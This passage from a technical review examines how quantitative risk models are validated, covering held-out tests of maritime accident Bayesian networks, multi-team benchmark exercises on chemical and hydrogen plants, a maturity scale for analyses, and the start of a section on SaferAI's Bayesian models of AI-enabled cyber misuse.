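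The circumstances of leaks can matter as much as their number. About 60% of the 78 Norwegian leaks happened while people were working on equipment, so the earlier example of welders at a leaking plant is fairly realistic. PLOFAM estimates leaks from the number of parts alone, so it could predict the right total without representing this work. A network that did the same, and treated ignition sources as independent of leaks, would pass a test on leak counts and still give too low a probability of explosion. To find that error, an engineer would have to record what else was happening at the time of each leak, such as whether anyone was welding nearby.

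## Tests on accident records held back from the model

Some marine networks contain almost no expert judgement about probabilities. Their builders collect several hundred accident reports, use an algorithm to learn the arrows and probability tables, and hold back some reports for an out-of-sample test. Four recent studies of this kind report that their networks were right at least 90% of the time. These scores measure how well a network identifies the type or severity of an accident that has already happened.

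### How an algorithm learns a network

The simplest method is naive Bayes. One node stands for the outcome, such as the type of accident, and an arrow runs from it to every recorded factor, such as ship type or weather. The arrows point from effect to cause because this makes the tables easy to fill by counting. The method assumes that the factors are independent of each other once the type of accident is known.

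Suppose 40% of the accidents in a database are groundings and 60% are collisions. Of the groundings, 60% happened at night and 70% in shallow water. For collisions, the figures are 30% and 20%. For an accident at night in shallow water, the analyst calculates 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.168 for a grounding and 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 for a collision. The probability that it was a grounding is 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.036) = 0.82.

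The independence assumption distorts the probability when factors overlap. If the database also has a column for darkness, which always matches the column for night, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice and the probability rises to 0.90. Accident databases have many such overlaps. For example, length, breadth, draught, deadweight, gross tonnage and engine power all depend on the ship's size.

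Tree-augmented naive Bayes reduces the problem by allowing each factor one more arrow, from another factor. For every pair of factors X and Y, the algorithm calculates how much one reveals about the other among accidents of the same type C:

sum of p(x, y, c) × log [p(x, y | c) / (p(x | c) p(y | c))].

The 23 factors form 253 pairs. From these possible links, the algorithm keeps the set of 22 with the largest total that connects all the factors without forming a loop. In the example, it would link darkness to night, and the probability would return to 0.82. When six measures of ship size overlap, it removes only part of the double counting.

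The extra arrows also require larger tables. *Data-driven Bayesian network for risk analysis of global maritime accidents* (Li, Ren and Yang, 2022) distinguishes 11 types of accident, 11 types of ship and 11 kinds of location, such as a canal or the open sea. If the algorithm links ship type to location, the table for ship type needs 121 rows. The paper's 402 accidents would average about three per row.

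### Four studies of the same accidents

Li, Ren and Yang started with 1,105 accidents from 2017 to 2021 in the database of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. They added ship details from Lloyd's Register Fairplay and discarded incomplete records, which left 402 accidents.

Three later studies used the same collection. *A data-driven risk model for maritime casualty analysis* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2023) predicted how severe each accident was. *Dynamic evolution of maritime accidents* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) again predicted the type of accident, after removing 40 records to match an older study. *COVID crisis-aware maritime risk assessment* (Li, Jiao and colleagues) built separate severity networks for the years before and during the pandemic. All four studies of this collection used tree-augmented naive Bayes and held back a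 random fifth of the accidents.

| Study | Accidents | Outcome predicted | Held back | Correct | Correct if the answer is always the most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ren and Yang | 402 (2017–2021) | Type, 11 classes | 80 | 72 (90%) | 16 (20%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 402 (2017–2021) | Severity, 3 classes | 80 | 73 (91%) | 47 (59%) |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | 362 (2017–2021) | Type, 9 classes | 72 | 66 (92%) | 16 (22%) |
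| Li, Jiao and colleagues | 337 (2017–2019) | Severity, 3 classes | 68 | 64 (94%) | 46 (68%) |
| Li, Jiao and colleagues | 65 (2020–2021) | Severity, 3 classes | about 12 | all | about 60% |

None of the studies reports the baseline in the last column, but it follows from their other results. The five scores do not independently confirm each other, because they come from the same database and method, and Huanhuan Li and Zaili Yang worked on all four studies.

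### What a score of 90% means

Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the others. Suppose that 170 of 200 test accidents (85%) are minor and 30 are serious. A model that always predicts "minor" is right 85% of the time but finds none of the serious accidents. A network that finds 24 of the 30 serious accidents but wrongly labels 20 minor ones as serious is far more useful, yet its accuracy is only two points higher, at 87%.

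In the IMO data, the most common class is "very serious", which covers any accident with a death or the loss of the ship. Always predicting this class would have been 59% accurate in the test by Zhou and colleagues. Their network was 91% accurate, a real improvement on this simplest baseline. It correctly classified 45 of the 47 very serious accidents, 22 of the 27 serious ones and all six of the less serious ones.

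A better baseline would use only the most informative factor in this network, the type of accident. It would label groundings and impacts with fixed objects "serious" and all other accidents "very serious". Combining the severity figures from Zhou and colleagues with the number of accidents of each type in Li, Ren and Yang shows that this rule would be right for about 68% of the 402 accidents. The other 23 factors therefore account for a gain of about 23 percentage points, rather than the 32-point gain over the crude baseline.

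All four studies also report Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, chance alone would give 47% agreement, so kappa is (0.9125 − 0.474) / (1 − 0.474) = 0.83. Kappa is a useful correction for class imbalance because always answering "very serious" would give a kappa of 0. Li, Zhou and colleagues count kappa as a separate method among their five ways of validating the network, although it is calculated from the same 80 predictions as the accuracy.

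The test sets are also small. If a network gets 72 of 80 accidents right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 95%, so the differences between the four studies mean little. Cross-validation would have used each of the 402 accidents for testing once and more than halved that range. Li, Jiao and colleagues repeated their random split several times in preliminary experiments and report that the results were consistent, but not how much they varied.

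The smallest tests provide almost no evidence of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also built a network from only the 11 accidents of 2021 and tested it on three of them. It got all three right, but a network with a true accuracy of 50% would get all three right one time in eight.

### Whether the test accidents were new to the network

The results for flooding, the rarest type of accident, give a reason to doubt some of these scores. Only three of the 362 accidents in the study by Li, Zhou and colleagues were floodings, and two of those were in the test set. The network identified both, although it had only one flooding to learn from. In the study by Li, Ren and Yang, the network also identified both floodings in the test set after training on only one.

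This could be luck, but the published probabilities suggest that the network may have been tested on accidents it was trained on. The training records contain one flooding in 290 accidents, and a network fitted only to them would give flooding a probability of about 0.4%. The network that Li, Zhou and colleagues published gives 0.85%, almost exactly the share in the full data, so they must have fitted it to all 362 accidents. They may have trained another network for the test, but they do not describe one. If they tested the published network, the 92% measures only how well it reproduces its own training data. Li, Ren and Yang state that they built their model from the training records, although the network they published also matches the full data.

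Li, Zhou and colleagues also built a network for each year. The 2017 network predicted 23 of 24 test accidents correctly, and those for 2018 to 2021 made no errors. The positive trend in accuracy that the researchers describe comes from that one error. If each network was tested on a fifth of its year's accidents, the five together made one error in about 72 cases, while the network for all years made six. Networks usually predict new cases better when they learn from more data. Better results from less data are more typical of tests on training data, because a small dataset is easier to fit closely.

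Even a strict separation would leave a problem with the inputs, because someone filled in many of the factors after reading the investigation report. In the coding scheme of Li, Ren and Yang, a ship's condition is "good" if it was in good condition or if its condition had nothing to do with the accident. The ergonomic design is "bad" if, for instance, the ship was not stable enough, and a ship with that entry is more likely to have capsized. The network's accuracy therefore depends partly on investigators' conclusions, which are not available before an accident.

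An analyst could estimate how much of the score came from hindsight by repeating the test with only the factors known when the ship set out, such as its type, age, size and route. The estimate would be the drop in accuracy.

### Records without safe voyages

A database that contains only accidents cannot show how much a factor raises the risk of an accident. Suppose a fleet has 100 groundings in a million hours of sailing, and 60 of them happen at night. Comparing the risk at night with the risk by day also requires the number of hours sailed at night.

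| Share of sailing hours at night | Groundings per 100,000 hours at night | Groundings per 100,000 hours by day | Night rate divided by day rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 20 | 5.7 | 3.5 |

In the first case night has no effect, and in the second it raises the rate 3.5 times. The accident records are identical, so the algorithm would learn the same network from both fleets and the network would get the same score on held-back accidents. No test on accident records alone can distinguish the two cases.

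Li, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly treat a group's share of accidents as its risk. In their accident data, 43.7% of the ships had a single hull and 17.4% had a double bottom, and they conclude that single-hull ships are more vulnerable. But if half of all ships at sea had single hulls, those ships would have had fewer accidents than expected. These figures therefore do not support the conclusion, though it may still be true, since a second layer of steel plausibly helps.

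The same problem affects single predictions. Li, Ren and Yang tested their network on a bulk carrier that collided with a fishing vessel on a Chinese inland waterway in January 2022. The network gave a collision a probability of 91.4%, which they later call the model's "prediction accuracy". This figure is the probability of a collision given that there was an accident. If the ship had a 1 in 100,000 chance of any accident on that voyage, its chance of a collision was about 1 in 109,000. The network would also have given 91.4% for a ship that arrived safely in the same circumstances.

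They suggest that insurers could use the network to set prices and that maritime authorities could use it to give early warnings. Both uses require knowing how likely an accident is. An analyst could estimate this by adding accident-free voyages from ship-tracking data, at least for factors those data record, such as location, speed and time of day. Fatigue on the bridge would be much harder to include.

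### Calibration and simpler models

None of the four studies reports calibration. They report several measures of discrimination, such as the area under the curve, but these would not reveal probabilities that are much too extreme.

Double counting gives some reason to expect such probabilities, because it pushes them towards 0 and 1. In one scenario the network of Zhou and colleagues gives a "very serious" outcome a probability of 99.7%. Their network was wrong in seven of its 80 test cases. If it had typically given its chosen answer a probability of 99%, and those probabilities were accurate, it should have been wrong about once. The paper does not give the probabilities for the test accidents, so readers cannot check them against the results. The researchers could do this quickly by grouping the test accidents by stated probability and counting how often the network was right in each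 group.

The studies also do not properly compare their models with a simpler one. Li, Ren and Yang chose tree-augmented naive Bayes over naive Bayes because earlier research had found the tree-augmented version more accurate, but they did not test both on their own accident data. With so few records for each row of the probability tables, naive Bayes might have done as well.

Li, Zhou and colleagues compared two structures for predicting severity, a tree-augmented network and a "layered" network in which severity depends directly only on the type of accident. For a set of ship conditions and a set of weather and traffic conditions, the tree-augmented network gave "very serious" probabilities of 99.4% and 98.7%, while the layered network gave 74.7% and 89.2%. They then searched the database for accidents that matched these conditions and found three, all very serious. On this basis they judged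 the tree-augmented network more accurate.

Three accidents with the same outcome cannot support that judgement. A model that gave every accident a 100% probability of being very serious would have done better than either network. The three accidents also came from the data used to build the networks.

### Whether the learned relations last

A random split mixes accidents from all years, so the test accidents come from the same period, and the same reporting practices, as the training accidents. Users need a network that works on later accidents. The closest these studies come to testing this is with two collisions from 2022, the one on the inland waterway and another off the Chinese coast that Li, Zhou and colleagues used. Their network gave the second a 99.1% probability of being a collision, but a model that always predicted "collision" would also have been right both times.

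To see how accidents had changed, Li, Zhou and colleagues compared their network with the one that Fan and colleagues had built from 161 accidents between 2012 and 2017. They entered the same ship conditions into both, including an age of more than 20 years and poor ergonomic design. The probability of a collision was 82.2% in the older network and 6.8% in the newer one, where capsizing was the most likely accident at 38.1%. For bad weather at night near a port, the most likely accident changed from grounding (63.5%) to sinking (50.6%).

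These differences may not reflect real changes at sea, because the two studies also used different methods and data. The older network used naive Bayes, had 16 factors instead of 23 and was built from British and Canadian reports instead of a worldwide database. Only one accident in the newer data appears to match the scenario's ship conditions, so the 6.8% is mostly extrapolation. Li, Zhou and colleagues do interpret the differences as real changes and credit modern navigation equipment with preventing collisions, although the scenario concerns old ships. If they are right, a network would be out of date within a few years.

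Some of the apparent changes come from new definitions. The older study had only two speed classes, normal and fast. The newer one added a class for ships below 6 knots, which took almost half of the accidents, and the share at "normal" speed fell from 87.1% to 30.6%. The newer database also leaves out many fishing-vessel accidents because the records were incomplete. Fishing vessels are mostly small, so their omission may explain part of the rise in the share of accidents involving ships over 100 metres, from 29.6% to 60.4%. The abstract presents this as a rise in the risk linked to large ships.

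The pandemic study is a better comparison, because Li, Jiao and colleagues used the same database and method for both periods. Some relations barely changed. The probability that an accident was very serious rose from 96.6% to 97.9% for occupational accidents and from 92.2% to 94.6% for sinkings. These high probabilities are unsurprising, since a ship that sinks is usually lost, and an accident in which a ship is lost is very serious by definition.

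Other relations changed a great deal. For container ships, the probability of a very serious outcome fell from 68.5% to 12.6%. The later network came from only 65 accidents, or about seven for each of its nine ship types. If there were seven container ships and the true probability was still 68.5%, the chance that at most one had a very serious accident would be about 1 in 200. But the tables for the two periods share more than 30 such comparisons, so one result this extreme would not be very surprising. It would be strong evidence of a real change if the researchers had picked container ships in advance.

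The records also became less complete. The study includes 144 of the 451 accidents that the IMO listed for 2017, but only 11 of the 163 for 2021. Investigations take time, and the reports that appear first may cover different kinds of accident from those that appear later. Some of the difference between the periods could therefore come from which reports were available.

Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest instability. They built five networks from overlapping periods, all ending in 2021, and used each to estimate the probability of a very serious outcome in adverse conditions such as darkness and bad weather. The probability was 98.8% with all 402 accidents, 98.3% with the latest 258 and 97.9% with the latest 140. It fell to 18.8% with the latest 65, but was 97.9% again with the 11 from 2021 alone. All five networks had scored at least 90% on their random test sets, so a good score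 on typical accidents did not guarantee a reliable estimate for an unusual combination of conditions.

Li, Jiao and colleagues already have the data to test the network trained on 2017–2019 on the 65 accidents from 2020 and 2021. Always predicting "very serious" would be right for about 60% of these accidents. If the learned relations still held, the network should get about 60 of the 65 right. A score near 40 would mean that it had learned little of use for the later period. The difference is large enough to detect even in this small sample, although a poor score would not be enough to tell whether the accidents or the reporting had changed.

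An analyst could also split the records by region, training a network on accidents outside Europe and testing it on European ones. The result would matter to a coastguard that wanted to use a worldwide network in its own waters. None of the four studies did this. The two networks in the comparison with Fan and colleagues differed in both region and period, and neither was tested on the other's accidents.

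Pipelines and process plants are in some ways better suited to these tests, because operators also know about the equipment that did not fail. A pipeline company has the length, age and material of every section, including those that have never leaked. It could hold back some of these records and test whether a network predicts leaks, as in the example of 1,000 plant-years. It should hold back whole pipelines or later years instead of random sections, because neighbouring sections share soil, steel and maintenance crews. Holding back later years would reveal changes like the fall in Norwegian offshore leaks after 2011.

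## Benchmark exercises in which separate teams assess the same plant

When there are too few accident records to test a model, its users can ask other teams to analyse the same plant and compare the results. If, for example, four teams estimate the yearly probability of an explosion at the plant in the leak example as 0.00017, 0.0017, 0.017 and 0.17, each estimate is ten times the one before, so at most one can be accurate to within a factor of three, whatever the true probability is.

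Agreement between the teams would show much less than disagreement, because the teams, like expert reviewers, might all have relied on the same handbook. Rae and colleagues therefore treat these exercises as able to rebut a claim of accuracy but not to confirm it.

The published exercises tested risk analysis in general. The teams mostly used fault trees, event trees, checklists and generic failure rates, and the organisers did not ask them to build Bayesian networks.

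### The European exercises

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated the first exercise on chemical plants between 1988 and 1990. Eleven teams took part, and CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the installation as an ammonia store. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the teams' final results differed very widely, but that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. A plan in CORDIS, apparently for the same exercise, included a sensible way to trace them. Two teams would run the same software in the same quick mode, and one would also run it in a more detailed mode. The two quick runs could then differ only because of the teams, while a change in results when the same team switched to the detailed mode would come from the method.

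The follow-up project, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) gives its results in detail. Seven teams analysed another ammonia store, which had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten pressurised tanks, pipelines, and unloading points for ships and trucks. The teams had the same plant documents, one site visit and the same answers to their questions, but chose their own methods and failure data. They agreed on 11 accidents that every team would analyse.

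*Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment in Central and Eastern European Countries* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes a third exercise, in which national teams reviewed an existing risk analysis of a Hungarian plant that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol. The teams took the point of view of a government inspector, and all used the same software. This design can show how much inspectors differ in judging an analysis, but not how much teams would differ if each started from scratch.

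### How far apart the ASSURANCE estimates were

Six of the seven ASSURANCE teams estimated yearly frequencies for the 11 accidents. The organisers compared the results and found that the teams had understood some facts about the plant differently. They then gave all the teams the same values for several of these, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after the recalculation.

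| Accident | First estimates | With shared plant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Break in the 8-inch feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Break in the 4-inch pipe to the fertiliser plant | 12 | 19 |
| Break in the 10-inch discharge pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in the 20-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank | 100 | 15 |
| Break in the 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
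| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a ship's tank | 250 | 250 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 100 | 50 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

The median ratio fell from 150 to 44. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck unloading arm, but their figures for the truck's tank do not fit this description. One team raised its estimate for the tank accident about 600-fold in the second round, but Lauridsen and colleagues do not explain why.

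For the truck unloading arm, five of the six estimates lay between 0.00000015 and 0.000006 a year, and the sixth was 0.0021. The sixth team had divided the accident into four causes: a mechanical break, a truck moving off too early, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. It found generic data only for the mechanical break, so it guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic. The estimate may still be closer to the truth than the others, since a truck that drives off while connected can break the arm.

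The exercise cannot show which estimate of the break frequency is most accurate, but delivery records could. The plant was assumed to receive ten trucks a year, so the highest estimate implies about 21 breaks per 100,000 deliveries, and the next highest implies 0.06 per 100,000.

The teams also disagreed about the risk to people living nearby. Each team mapped the zone in which someone who never left would have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed each year. The zone's average radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, a 110-fold difference in area. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the estimated number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000.

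The Dutch limit at that frequency would be 10 people, so every team that calculated this risk found the plant unacceptable. The organisers had invented a dense population around the plant, which pushed the risk far above the limit. Very rough estimates can be enough for a decision when the risk is that far above the limit, but not when the estimate is just below it, as in the leak example.

### Whether teams differed by six orders of magnitude

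Rae and colleagues write that the European exercises commonly found differences of more than three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) and as many as six (a factor of a million). The ASSURANCE results only partly support this. Four of the 11 accidents had a spread above 1,000 in the first round, and two did in the second. The largest spread was 25,000, or 4.4 orders of magnitude.

For ASSURANCE, Rae and colleagues cite a paper that Markert and colleagues wrote before anyone had compared the teams' frequencies, so it contains no figure for the spread. The six orders of magnitude could come from the 1988–1990 exercise, or from estimates of how often a given number of people would die. Those estimates can differ more than the release frequencies in the table because they combine disagreements about frequency and consequences.

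Rae and colleagues also say the teams had the same source data. In ASSURANCE, the teams had the same plant documents, but their failure rates came from many different handbooks and databases.

A 44-fold spread in the estimates is still far too wide for most comparisons with a numerical limit. But "up to four orders of magnitude, and usually one or two once the teams agree on the facts" is a better summary of ASSURANCE than "up to six". Rae and colleagues did a similar check themselves, tracing a published claim that fault trees underestimate risk "often by many orders of magnitude" back to a hypothetical remark.

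### Why the teams disagreed

Some of the disagreement came from differences over basic facts. One team counted 10 metres of 8-inch feed pipe and another counted 1,000. One team assumed that the 10-inch discharge pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed year-round use. Fixing the length and the hours of use reduced the spread for the discharge pipe from 20,000 to 6.

Such misunderstandings may be rarer in ordinary work. In *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues point out that the teams had unusually little contact with plant staff, because all questions went through the organisers. The second round is therefore probably a fairer test of the methods. But an ordinary risk analysis has no second team, so nobody may notice if an analyst counts the wrong length of pipe.

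Other differences remained after the teams agreed on the facts. The teams used different failure databases, and some took different numbers from the same database. Only some included valves and flanges in the failure rate of a pipe. One team multiplied generic rates by five to allow for conditions such as vibration and corrosion.

The teams defined "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall held, and one assumed that 40% of the roof failed. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that scenario definitions and the analysts' assumptions are probably the most important source of uncertainty.

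Gaps in scientific knowledge also contributed to the differences between the teams' estimates. For a spill of refrigerated ammonia from a ship's tank onto water, estimates of how much would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. In still weather, estimates of how far a deadly concentration would reach ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

### A hydrogen filling station

*Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods Applied to a Virtual Hydrogen Refuelling Station*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, reports a later European exercise that gave the teams more freedom and produced less comparable results. Nine organisations from seven countries received the design of an imaginary filling station near flats, shops and a school. The organisers suggested failure rates, but the teams could use their own. Only two teams calculated the risk to individuals and to the surrounding population, and their results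 differed considerably.

Two teams used a risk matrix, a grid that sorts accidents by likelihood and severity. One put more than 20 accidents in the red zone, where the risk is too high, and the other put every accident in the green zone. The teams had also divided the axes of their grids differently, so the colours did not mean the same thing and the results do not completely contradict each other.

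The teams also disagreed about ignition. Their estimates of the probability that escaping hydrogen would not ignite ranged from 0 to 0.85, so one team could predict nearly seven times as many fires and explosions as another, even with identical leak rates.

The organisers then gave six of the teams four precisely defined leaks and asked them to estimate only the consequences. For an 8-millimetre leak inside the compressor building, the estimated release rates were all between 0.83 and 1.37 kilograms per second, but the estimated explosion pressures ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar. The lowest pressure is based on the assumption that the walls give way early and release the pressure, and the highest on the assumption that they are strong. The team that estimated 12 bar with a detailed simulation also got 0.4 bar with a simpler method. A difference between two teams' estimates may therefore have little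 to do with the teams themselves.

### Exercises since 2014 and ship collisions

Complete parallel analyses of one plant seem to have been rare since Rae and colleagues wrote in 2014. More recent comparisons cover narrower questions. *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* (Allford and Wood, 2021) covers methods for analysing past accidents. *Exploring discrepancies between consequence analysis software* (Saturnino, Àgueda and colleagues, 2025) compares programs that calculate the effects of a release.

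Even a single program can produce very different results. Attia and Sinha found that the toxic consequences in their offshore case differed more than 31-fold depending on which of two criteria they used to class a release as continuous or instantaneous.

For ship collisions, the Gulf of Finland ferry study partly substitutes for a benchmark exercise by comparing figures from a simulator and from accident statistics, which differ ninefold. But one team produced both figures, so the comparison does not show how much separate teams would differ.

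A proper exercise would give several teams the same ship-tracking records for one waterway and ask each to predict the yearly number of collisions. The organisers could then check the predictions against the collisions that occurred, which is rarely possible for a chemical plant. If one team predicted the Gulf's recorded rate of about 0.2 collisions a year and another predicted nine times as many, the first would expect 4 collisions over 20 years and the second would expect 36.

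### Whether Bayesian networks have the same problem

A Bayesian network needs the same failure rates, scenario definitions and plant facts as a fault tree. Suppose two teams use the leak network and agree that each metre of pipe has a 0.0001 chance of leaking in a year. One team counts 1,000 metres of pipe and gets a leak probability of about 0.1 and an explosion probability of 0.0165. The other counts 10 metres and gets a leak probability of 0.001 and an explosion probability of 0.0029. Both teams have calculated correctly, but they cannot determine from the network which length to use.

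A Bayesian network can make disagreements easier to find, but only if the teams publish their probability tables and record where each number came from. The two teams could then compare their graphs and tables, see that only the leak probability differed, and look up the length of the pipe. A well-documented fault tree would also reveal the difference.

One argument for Bayesian methods is that they let teams learn from shared data. Suppose one team expects 0.001 leaks a year and gives this estimate the weight of one leak in 1,000 years of experience. Another expects 0.1 leaks a year and gives this the weight of one leak in 10 years. Both then receive records of 20 leaks in 1,000 plant-years. Under a standard formula for updating rates, the first team's estimate becomes 21/2,000 = 0.0105 and the second's becomes 21/1,010 = 0.0208. The estimates differed by a factor of 100 before the update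 and differ by a factor of about two after it.

Very rare accidents provide little data for updating the teams' estimates. Suppose one team estimates one accident in a million years and another estimates one in 10,000 years, and each gives its estimate the same weight as one accident observed over that period. After 40 years without an accident, their updated estimates would still differ almost exactly 100-fold. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, recommend Bayesian updating with data from similar plants, and from near misses as well as accidents. They say process safety practitioners remain reluctant to use it, although Kaplan and Garrick proposed it in 1981.

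Networks can also carry uncertainty through to the result, so that a team reports a range instead of a single number. Pasman and Rogers note that analysts' results can differ by orders of magnitude, especially when they leave uncertainty out. But a range helps only if it is wide enough. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an early exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. If the builders of a network are equally overconfident, the network will produce a range that is too narrow.

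The same applies to dependence between failures. Rae and colleagues once saw an estimate of 10⁻⁷² for the probability that a mechanical containment system would fail when needed. The analyst had assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. Twelve bolts that each fail with a probability of one in a million would give exactly this figure. Adding a one in 100,000 chance of a load that breaks all the bolts together would raise it to about 10⁻⁵. A Bayesian network can easily include this common cause, but only if the analyst thinks of it.

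There is also some evidence that teams use the networks differently. Pasman and Rogers describe a study by Graydon and Holloway of 12 techniques for judging how much confidence a safety argument deserves. Five used Bayesian networks, and each of the five calculated the node probabilities differently. Graydon and Holloway found a case for each of the 12 techniques in which it gave an implausible answer. Because these networks estimate confidence in an argument rather than accident frequency, the finding is only indirect evidence about the networks used in plant and marine safety.

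Most of the disagreement between teams probably carries over to Bayesian networks, because most of its known causes arise before anyone calculates a probability. A direct test would have one set of teams use fault trees and another use Bayesian networks to assess the same plant with the same failure data, and compare the spread of results within each set.

### Three claims about risk analysis

Rae and colleagues used the benchmark exercises to judge three claims that people make for quantitative risk analysis, ranging from the strongest to the weakest.

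| Claim | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world accuracy | The estimate of total risk is accurate enough for correct decisions | False |
| Cost-effective usefulness | The analysis improves safety measurably more than similar work without numbers | Unsupported, but not refuted |
| Mere usefulness | The analysis has some benefit, but no more than other techniques | Plausible, but of little help in defending an expensive method |

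The first verdict is fair when applied to the claim that any competent team's risk estimate can be trusted. It is too sweeping for individual decisions, because some need more accuracy than others. A 44-fold error would not matter if a plant's estimated risk were 10,000 times below the limit. Rae and colleagues themselves say that flaws in risk analysis in general do not prove that a particular analysis is flawed.

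The second claim resembles George Apostolakis's 2004 defence of quantitative risk analysis. Rae and colleagues say he argued that quantification is needed to rank accident scenarios, help the people involved communicate, combine knowledge from different disciplines and show where more research is needed, and that he chose not to defend the estimate of total risk. On this view, the teams in a benchmark exercise could all produce useful analyses even if their totals differed greatly.

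ASSURANCE offers some support for the argument about ranking. All six teams that estimated frequencies ranked the ship unloading arm first once they shared the plant facts. Four ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last, and the other two ranked the refrigerated tank last. The teams agreed much more closely on the rankings than on the frequencies themselves.

Ranking accidents by likelihood is not enough to set priorities, because risk also depends on consequences, and the teams disagreed about those too. The seventh team almost reversed the likelihood ranking. It counted how many independent failures each accident would require, which placed the ship unloading arm among the least likely accidents and the truck's tank among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute this difference to the team's failure to consider how reliable each safety barrier was. The ranking therefore depended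 on the method, although it was fairly stable among teams that used probabilities.

The argument about exposing uncertainty also has some support, but much of the uncertainty in ASSURANCE became visible only when the organisers compared the teams. Working alone, a team that assumed 8% of the spilled ammonia would evaporate might never have learned that another assumed 60%. Rae and colleagues suggest that commissioning several analyses from people with different backgrounds could be a cost-effective way to learn about safety.

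Nobody seems to have properly tested whether estimating probabilities adds anything to a safety assessment. An experiment could give two groups the same plant and the same amount of time, and let only one group estimate probabilities. The researchers could then count the distinct chains of causes each group found, a measure that Rae and colleagues mention as good practice for comparing hazard analyses.

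In part of their 2017 review, Goerlandt and colleagues discussed the same problem, covering what people claim quantitative risk analysis can do, what evidence there is that it is valid for those purposes, and how effective the validation methods are. The shortage of research they noted is consistent with the literature search by Rae and colleagues, which found very little direct evidence for or against any of the three claims.

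### A maturity model for individual analyses

Rae and colleagues also developed a scale for individual analyses, because a regulator cannot decide whether to trust a particular report from a verdict on the whole field. The scale lists 78 possible flaws and assigns each to one of four levels. An analysis reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws that belong to the levels below.

| Level | State of the analysis |
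|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | The record is too incomplete for a reviewer to reconstruct the work |
| 2. Invalid | Flaws cause much more uncertainty than the subject itself |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | Flaws cause about as much uncertainty as the subject itself |
| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent people can still disagree because data or scientific knowledge are lacking |
| Ω. Ideal | No systematic uncertainty remains, which is impossible in practice |

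Rae and colleagues compared the list of flaws with nine published peer reviews of risk analyses, on subjects from the space shuttle to gluten in food. All but two of the flaws appeared in at least one review, which is good evidence that the flaws are realistic. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because they added any new flaw they found in their sources. The order of the levels rests mainly on their judgement, and they call the model a hypothesis.

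The scale needs little change to apply to Bayesian networks. A network published without its probability tables would be at level 1, however sophisticated its structure, because nobody could repeat the calculation. A fully documented network that left out human error without saying so would be at level 2. A network whose only fault was to treat leaks and ignition sources as independent, when welders make them occur together, would be at level 3.

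Two teams may disagree even at Level 4. Competent analysts could differ on the share of spilled ammonia that evaporates from water, and a careful network would also have needed a number for it. At that level, a reader can reasonably expect a clear statement of the disputed number and of how much the result would change with another team's value.

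## Bayesian networks of AI risk and the checks they report

Nobody has records of an AI catastrophe, so Bayesian networks of one have to rely on expert judgement and on evidence about smaller harms. The most detailed published models cover cyberattacks in which criminals or governments misuse AI. Others estimate the chance that people lose control of AI. The papers report several kinds of check on these models, but none compares predictions with outcomes.

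### SaferAI's cyber-misuse models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine Bayesian networks built by the research organisation SaferAI, each for a different combination of attacker, target and method. Each network estimates a yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The models treat an attack as a series of up to 14 steps, all of which must succeed, so the probability of success is also a product.

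AI enters the models through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For each benchmark, a node records the hardest task that an AI system can solve, and the other factors depend on that node. In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $50,000, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. If an AI system doubles the number of attackers, triples their success rate and raises the damage per success by half, the expected loss rises to $9 million a year.

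The team took its figures for a world without AI from threat reports, case studies and expert feedback. One specialist reviewed each of these baseline models, and the team usually accepted the specialist's suggested changes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that showing reviewers a finished model may pull their estimates towards its numbers.

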